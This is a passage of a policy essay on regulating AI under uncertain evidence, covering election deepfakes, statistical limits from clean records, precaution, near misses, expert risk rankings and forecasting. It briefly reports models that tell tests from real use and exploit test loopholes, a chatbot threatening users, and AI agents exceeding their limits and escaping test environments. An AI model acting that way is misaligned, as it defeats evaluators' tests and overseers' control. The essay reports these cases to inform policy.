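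Descriptions of particular plots are more informative than totals. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI interrupted a real plot by a known actor, but the case is poor evidence that precautions prevent harm altogether, because legitimate outlets had already published some of the articles.

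One fake did get past the companies in the Texas Senate race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, linked to Russia and probably made with AI, that falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims. This was close to what people had feared in 2024. Javaid reports that Talarico won, so the video did not decide the race, but it may have cost him votes.

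### Seventy-two quiet elections

Suppose a researcher studies 72 national elections, roughly as many as countries held in 2024, and finds none in which an AI fake changed the result. Seventy-two elections are too few to show that this almost never happens.

Let *p* be the chance that a fake alters any one election. The chance of seeing no altered result in 72 is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 72 times. Statisticians often ask for the highest value of *p* at which such a clean record would still turn up one time in 20:

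*(1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.041*

A true rate of about 4 percent per election is therefore still compatible with the record. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 3 ÷ 72, or 4.2 percent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Cases with no harm | Rule-of-three limit | Exact limit | Harms in the next 1,000 cases at the exact limit |
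|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 28% | 283 |
| 72 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 41 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Ruling out a rate of one in 200 would take about 600 clean elections, which is far more than any postmortem has covered.

The limit should be higher, because the rule assumes that researchers would notice every altered result. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to about 8 percent. The rule also treats all elections alike, although a fake is very unlikely to reverse a landslide. If only 18 of the 72 elections were close, the limit for close elections is about 15 percent. Counting Romania's annulled vote as an AI case, which the court's reasons barely support, would give one event instead of none and a limit of about 6 percent. A limit from 2024 also doesn't carry over to later years, since campaigns used AI far more in 2026.

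The rule of three is a weak argument for law because it gives the same ceiling, a rate of 4 percent, for anything not known to have altered any of the 72 elections, including horoscopes. That ceiling depends only on the count. Field experiments in which campaign contact influenced almost nobody, and the wide margins in New Hampshire and Slovakia, are reasons to think that the true rate for deepfakes is well below 4 percent.

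How much 72 quiet elections should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. A common method treats that starting belief as if it came from earlier elections. Someone who expected fakes to alter one election in ten, with the confidence that ten earlier elections would justify, should now expect about one in 82. Someone who expected one in 200, with the confidence of 200 earlier elections, should now expect one in 272. The 2024 record is therefore strong evidence against predictions of upheaval, but it should barely change the minds of legislators who thought the danger was small but worth a law that imposed little burden, and few legislators said which view they held.

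The space shuttle Challenger shows how a clean record can mislead people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. By the rule of three, nine safe flights cannot exclude a failure rate above a quarter. NASA also had evidence of danger beyond the flight count. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster.

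### Harms that may be measured too late

A country that misjudges the danger deepfakes pose to a close election can learn from the next one, but some harms are too rare and severe to learn from in this way. An accident with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is a 99 percent chance that it won't happen in a given decade. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without an accident to rule out that rate. Anyone who insists on measured harm will therefore treat the danger as zero until the accident happens.

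Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their effects on society takes time to gather. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

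The dilemma is sharper for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. For AI-generated media, the evidence mainly shows that harm occurs, since they also say that systematic data on its extent remain limited. The evidence for other risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although the developers had not measured such a harm.

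Testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring result may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The report does not recommend policies, and the dilemma by itself favours neither side. One objection to regulating without evidence is that nobody can then say when to stop. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They are right that such estimates are uncertain. But refusing to estimate is not neutral, because a legislature that does nothing is acting as though the probability were close to zero. A rough range with written reasons, of the kind ozone scientists produced before 1987,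 at least lets critics challenge the reasoning.

### Arguing over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed California's election deepfake laws. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He had other objections, including that the bill ignored smaller models. But nobody had measured much harm from either election deepfakes or AI catastrophes, and he demanded evidence only for catastrophes, the less familiar danger.

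Many researchers have asked for the same standard. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" to justify highly committal policies. They proposed four steps: classifying the risks, researching how much AI adds to each, classifying possible policies, and planning which policies suit which circumstances. The second step is a sensible request and corresponds to the subtraction in the harm formula for deepfakes.

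Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, Microsoft corrected the fault but never published an account of its cause. Some effects are also easier to study than others. For example, it is easier to stop a model from making openly racist statements than to detect the subtler bias that remains. Companies that may face regulation also fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues note that the 2024 article omitted business affiliations for five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta.

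Calls for more evidence before regulating AI have also been compared with the tobacco industry's demands for more proof. In 1965, a doctor told Congress to wait for "reasonably positive evidence", which does resemble current arguments about AI. The comparison is limited, however, because the US Surgeon General had by then reviewed a large body of research and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The industry was disputing harm that scientists had measured, whereas for many AI risks no such measurements exist.

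More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. *Process* regulation governs how developers go about it, as nutrition labeling rules do. They argue that thin evidence is a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but a reason to pass a process rule, because the process rule will produce the evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering large models and reporting serious incidents.

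By this reasoning, a legislature unsure about deepfakes in 2024 should have required platforms to release usable records of AI advertising and postponed prohibitions.

Casper and colleagues understate the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for a company that spends billions on computing, but not for a small one that a badly drawn threshold includes by accident. The rules are also less neutral between risks than the paper suggests, because someone has to decide what the paperwork covers. A duty to report sudden incidents, for instance, would miss slow harms, as the incident databases do.

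The two camps have since moved closer together. Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Newsom's veto, accepted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 safety report. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence a costly restriction needs and who has to supply it.

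### Precaution and the risks on the other side

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting without proof. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to that. In 1998, campaigners and scientists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin set out a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

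Cass Sunstein, who had described availability cascades with Kuran, criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids everything, including itself, because every option carries risks. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Testing a drug for longer protects some people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease in the meantime. A ban on election deepfakes may protect voters from deception but also silence a satirist like Kohls, so the principle could justify blocking the ban as easily as imposing it.

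People still feel that the precautionary principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice some risks and overlook others, usually because the ones they notice come easily to mind. A legislature that applies the principle this way will regulate the risks it has heard most about.

Sunstein did not conclude that governments should wait for harm. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he thought it reasonable to give special weight to the worst outcome, while counting what the precaution costs. Where some probability is available, the comparison is simple. A precaution is worth taking, on average, when:

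*probability of harm > cost of precaution ÷ (size of harm × share of it prevented)*

If a safety measure costs $10 million and would prevent half of a $10 billion loss, it pays for itself whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.2 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is lower than that would take about 1,500 trials without such a loss. For harms of this sort, waiting for that much evidence means choosing to go without the measure.

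The inequality gives weaker support for regulating election deepfakes. The harm is large if a fake reverses a national election, and very large if the winner then dismantles the courts, so even a small probability could justify substantial regulation. But a label that few viewers notice prevents only a small share of that harm, and requiring it restricts some lawful speech. Such a weak remedy is justified only if the probability of harm is high, and the studies of 2024 are evidence about that probability.

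### Warning events

Before a speculative harm becomes a measured one, there is often a warning event, in which part of a disaster happens and the rest does not. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not heard the lessons from Davis-Besse and made the same mistake, with much worse results.

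American nuclear regulators have since studied such precursors systematically, because they make it possible to estimate the risk of an accident before there are any victims. If a type of near miss happens 20 times a year and one in 500 would turn into an accident, the accident should occur about once every 25 years. Regulators can count the near misses but still have to judge what share would become accidents, which is a narrower judgement than guessing the whole risk from nothing.

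In 2026, developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed warning events in which AI agents had exceeded their limits or attacked outside systems. In October, Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), an extract from an article by Toluse Olorunnipa in The Atlantic, discussed the summer's reports of agents escaping their test environments alongside researchers' tests of election safeguards, which had also gone badly.

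The incidents were not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems at the time lacked the ability to pose that risk. The later disclosures do not refute this judgement, but they make it unwise to rely on it for long. They also show that worries about agents are not purely hypothetical.

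Warning events can also mislead. The New Hampshire robocall was a warning event, but nobody repeated it in 2024. A vivid incident can start a cascade whether or not the larger disaster it seemed to warn of was ever likely, so it matters whether similar events are becoming more frequent. This is hard to tell for AI agents because the disclosures come largely from the companies that run them, and a company that reports ten incidents may only be looking harder than one that reports none.

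## Ways to set AI safety priorities

Counting near misses can help regulators estimate how likely an accident is, but not how much it matters compared with a false debt notice or a faked nude photograph. Scholars have argued for more than 20 years about whether experts or the public should make that comparison.

### Whose judgement counts

Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001) concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". His 2005 book, also called *Laws of Fear*, proposed giving more decisions to politically insulated experts, who would weigh costs against benefits. On this view, public fear is largely error that experts filter out.

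Paul Slovic, whose research Sunstein was drawing on, disagreed. He had argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that the ranking of risks depends on how one defines risk: "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power". Ten deaths a year among mountaineers and ten among people living downwind of a factory look the same in a death count, although the factory's neighbours never consented to the danger.

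Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, added that people form views of risk that fit their idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who distrusts big business may find pollution more frightening than someone who distrusts government. If so, experts who discard a public fear may also discard the values behind it. Kahan and colleagues conceded that this could be the best argument for Sunstein's programme, because setting those values aside would stop rival groups from using risk law to endorse their own way of life.

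Kahan and Slovic (2006) said in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape experts' assessments too. Kahan and colleagues later ran an experiment that, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), grew out of the same dispute. They showed people a table of figures, described as the results of either a skin-cream trial or a gun ban. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately than people who were bad with numbers, but they were also more divided by party over the gun figures. This supports the idea that skill does not remove the influence of values, though experts may still know far more than the public about the facts in their own field.

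One way to tell whether a judgement reflects an error or a value is to change the facts and see whether the judgement changes. In Sunstein and Zeckhauser's experiment, the people who would pay no more to remove a risk ten times larger were making a mistake by almost any standard. The readers who feared false news less after a balanced article, but whose support for restricting speech did not fall, are harder to classify. They may have been defending a principle or may not have thought it through.

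Cultural cognition explains why groups disagree, but Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in the 2024 election. So if people support the deepfake laws because of a value, such as an objection to fabricating a candidate's words, that value is widely shared. A legislature that wants to defend it should say so, rather than justify the law by a danger to election results that the legislature has not estimated.

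One reasonable way to set priorities is to have experts estimate how likely and how large each harm is, and to let the public decide how much each kind of harm should count.

### Ranking the risks

Comparative risk assessment, the method used in *Unfinished Business*, spread quickly after 1987. *Comparative Risk and the States*, in Resources, reports that by 1988 three EPA regional offices and the states of Washington, Colorado and Pennsylvania had begun their own projects. Hammitt notes in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that state and local projects involved many more members of the public than federal ones did. He thinks this was because ranking risks requires knowing people's preferences, and risk assessors have no special expertise in those.

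In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new precautions and then assuming they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

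| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five risks had the highest severity scores, but the scores are so close that their order means little. The fifth, "false information," covers systems that mislead people inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation, such as an election deepfake, was a separate category that did not reach the top five. It ranked higher when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, with 22.1 percent naming it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure but only 20th by severity, so what worries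 experts can also differ from their own severity estimates.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent. If they overlapped completely, it would be about 21 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The events that count as catastrophes also differ greatly in severity. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold.

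Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have been more worried than experts in general, because some members had volunteered and each person rated only the risks they specialised in.

Hammitt points out that the ranking depends on how the risks are divided up, a problem that better experts would not solve. Air pollution may rank high as a single category, but if it is split into ozone, fine particles and carbon monoxide, some of the parts will rank low. Similarly, weapons and cyberattacks might rank lower separately than as a single AI risk.

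His main objection is that the size of a risk does not show where money will do the most good. He recommends ranking the available remedies by how much harm each prevents per dollar. This requires knowing what the remedies cost and how well they work, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel about either. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service (2002) also say such calculations cannot assess newly discovered or very long-term threats.

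### Three risks and one budget

Suppose a state can spend $10 million a year on one of three AI risks. All the figures here are invented.

- Benefits software wrongly cuts off claimants and costs them $40 million a year, which auditors have measured to within $5 million.
- Prank calls in cloned voices cause $2 million a year in recorded losses and perhaps $5 million in all, but they worry most residents.
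- AI agents that run payment systems have never caused a loss, but a failure would cost $20 billion. Three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

The expected loss from a payment failure is therefore $200 million, $20 million or $2 million a year, with an average of $74 million. The last column of the table assumes that the money would prevent half the benefits errors, 60 percent of the harm from prank calls or a quarter of the risk of a payment failure.

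| Risk | Measured harm | Residents very worried | Expected harm (range) | Harm $10 million would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits errors | $40m | 30% | $40m ($35–45m) | $20m |
| Prank calls | $2m | 65% | $5m ($1–15m) | $3m |
| Payment failure | $0 | 10% | $74m ($2–200m) | $18.5m |

Benefits errors rank first by measured harm, prank calls by public concern, and payment failure by expected harm. If the state ranks the remedies instead, as Hammitt advises, benefits errors again come first, narrowly ahead of payment failure.

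A study that showed which expert was right could change the decision. If the chance of a payment failure is 1 in 100, spending the money on that risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, compared with $20 million from fixing benefits errors. If either of the other experts is right, it would prevent $5 million or less, and the state should fix the benefits software. The two options prevent equal expected harm if the chance of a payment failure is 1 in 250.

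Without the study, the state would spend the money on benefits errors and prevent $20 million in harm. With it, the state would prevent $50 million in one case and $20 million in the other two, an average of $30 million. The study is therefore worth up to $10 million for a single year's decision. A better count of prank calls would be worth nothing for this decision, because even if the calls cost $15 million a year, spending the money on them would prevent only $9 million of that.

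The calculation can include public values explicitly. If residents decided that a dollar wrongly withheld by the government was as bad as two dollars lost in an accident, benefits errors would count as $80 million and would rank first by expected harm as well.

The weak point is the $74 million average, because 90 percent of it comes from the most alarmed expert. The middle estimate is only $20 million. The average is the right figure for expected harm if the three experts are equally credible, so their relative credibility matters a great deal.

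### Forecasts that somebody checks

One way to judge experts is to compare their earlier forecasts with what happened. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, has done this. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 bad events that experts had been asked about, such as election disputes that kill more than ten people. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45 percent, and 22 percent happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44 and 11 percent.

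The forecasts were still useful after two corrections. Little scored them by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20. Taking the median of all the experts improved the score to 0.17, and also adjusting for their past pessimism improved it to 0.10. The pessimism adjustment seems to have been based on the same 69 events, so it will probably work a little less well on new ones.

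Applying the same discount to every alarming forecast about AI would be a mistake. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Participants' short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to their views on long-term catastrophe, so a good short-term record would not settle which of the three payment experts to believe.

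Forecasts can be checked only if people give numbers, and prominent people have little reason to. The Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock as saying that the best they can do is tie, and that they risk losing status if they are wrong. They avoid that risk by using a metaphor such as "atomic bomb". Legislators could instead ask a panel for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel that surveys AI experts every month. AI systems could make forecasts cheaper. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system now ranks above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. AI systems may do worse on unprecedented dangers because they have little past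 data to learn from.

Before the 2026 midterms, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reported that expert forecasts, adjusted for pessimism, gave little chance that two or more losers of competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. A companion page, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), lists forecasts by experts, the public forecasting site Metaculus and AI systems, and keeps resolved and cancelled questions visible. Forecasters could treat deepfakes the same way, for example by estimating the chance that an AI-made message will give false voting instructions to more than 5,000 people before a given election, as the New Hampshire robocall did.

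### Rules with a trigger or an end date

A legislature can also account for uncertainty in a forecast with an "if-then" rule, which imposes a duty only when a stated warning sign appears. Legislators who think a danger is remote may accept such a rule because the burden is small if they are right.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises this approach for starting with a hazard, usually something an AI model can do, and then looking for ways it could cause harm. The essay recommends starting with the harm and tracing everything that contributes to it. Tests of a chatbot's individual answers, for example, can miss how its safety training weakens over long conversations. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, though weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

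This is good advice for harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes, the essay's example. It is less helpful for a rare catastrophe, where the trigger has to be a dangerous ability or a near miss.

A badly chosen trigger can also put a rule into effect for the wrong reason. If a state had decided in 2024 to restrict deepfakes once campaigns spent $50 million on AI ads, the rule would have taken effect in 2026, even though that spending included cartoons and ads with synthetic backgrounds. The number of realistic fakes that misrepresent a candidate would be a better trigger, although someone would have to collect that data.

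An expiry date deals with the opposite problem, a law that outlives the reason for it. Early AI laws will probably contain mistakes because of the evidence dilemma, and an expiry date forces legislators to vote on them again once they know more. This matters if, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest, fear increases support for regulation more than reassurance reduces it. Without a deadline, legislators have little reason to reopen a popular law that does not work.

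A law's expiry date has to leave time to learn something, which the short-lived Massachusetts law did not. Companies may also put off complying with a law they expect to lapse. Legislators who voted for a ban to protect their reputations have the same reason to renew it. A mandatory review helps with this last problem if an independent office must publish its findings before the vote, since members would then have a respectable reason to change their minds.

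### Getting the evidence

Reviews and triggers both need data, which is the main argument for making companies report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires some incident reporting, as do California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models. Required reports may not provide useful evidence, however. Amazon sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 1.1 million reports that were unusable.

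Companies should also have to report a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or transactions, so that regulators can calculate the rate of reported problems, as researchers did for self-driving vehicles. Regulators can compare a company's reports with complaints, court files and their own tests to check whether it has merely stopped looking for problems.

Election deepfakes rarely cause an incident that a company would notice, so researchers need access to the platforms' own data. CREST divides influence operations into effort, exposure and effect, which correspond roughly to the number of fakes, the people reached and the effect per person in the harm formula. Platform data would help most with measuring exposure. Reports on covert operations often rely on reach and engagement figures designed for marketing, which CREST considers likely to mislead, partly because automated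 accounts may inflate them. Researchers with access could try to exclude those accounts from the counts and find out how many voters saw a fake.

Access would not show whether those voters changed their minds or reveal fakes shared in private messages. CREST adds that some influence builds up over years of repeated targeting, which a study of one campaign would miss. It suggests comparing operations on several scales, including reach, audience resistance and real-world consequences. That could help officials decide which operation to deal with first, even if nobody could measure the total harm.

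### Two reviews of the deepfake laws

After the 2024 election, the R Street Institute urged policymakers to re-examine whether the new state restrictions were necessary and effective. It gave three reasons why AI had caused no widespread disruption: months of publicity had warned voters, fact-checkers could still detect the fakes, and Trump's clear victory had left little opportunity to use AI to cast doubt on the count. If those reasons are right, they support keeping watch as much as relaxing the laws, because better tools could make fakes harder to detect and a future result could be disputed.

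A review in early 2025 and another after the 2026 midterms could have asked the same questions and received different answers.

| Question | Early 2025 | After the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| How common were deceptive fakes? | 39 deceptive cases in WIRED's worldwide list | Realistic attack ads by named campaigns; anonymous fakes still uncounted |
| Did the laws reach them? | The FCC fined the robocaller under an older caller-ID law | A Russia-linked video was probably beyond any state's reach |
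| Did campaigns label their ads? | No reliable count | 73% of known AI ads to 11 October had no disclaimer, some of them lawfully |
| Could fakes be detected? | Usually, for famous people | Most chatbots failed when testers asked them |
| Whom did the laws burden? | A satirist in California | Also a satirical website in Hawaii and a political committee in Montana |

The 2025 review could have justified smaller changes to the laws, though probably not repealing all of them, since one election is weak evidence about the next. States could have required Meta and Google to add the column on AI use that Brennen and colleagues wanted, in time to record the surge of 2026. They could have reworded labels to tell viewers that an event never happened, not only that somebody used AI. They could also have protected parody more clearly, since the first California ruling was available. But Vermont's legislators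 passed their bill despite an expert's doubts, so a review with no deadline for a decision might have changed nothing.

Legislatures meeting in early 2027 have a better opportunity to test disclaimer laws, because AI ads ran in states with and without them. A reviewer could compare how often the same sponsors labelled similar ads in each group of states. If they labelled about the same share in both, the laws probably had little effect on campaigns' behaviour. The comparison would have to leave out ads that a state's law did not cover, such as those shown outside its time limits. Reviewers should also look separately at races with narrow margins.

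A review could also consider false voting instructions that depict no candidate, which most of the laws don't cover. Before writing a new rule, a state should check whether its voter suppression law already covers such instructions.
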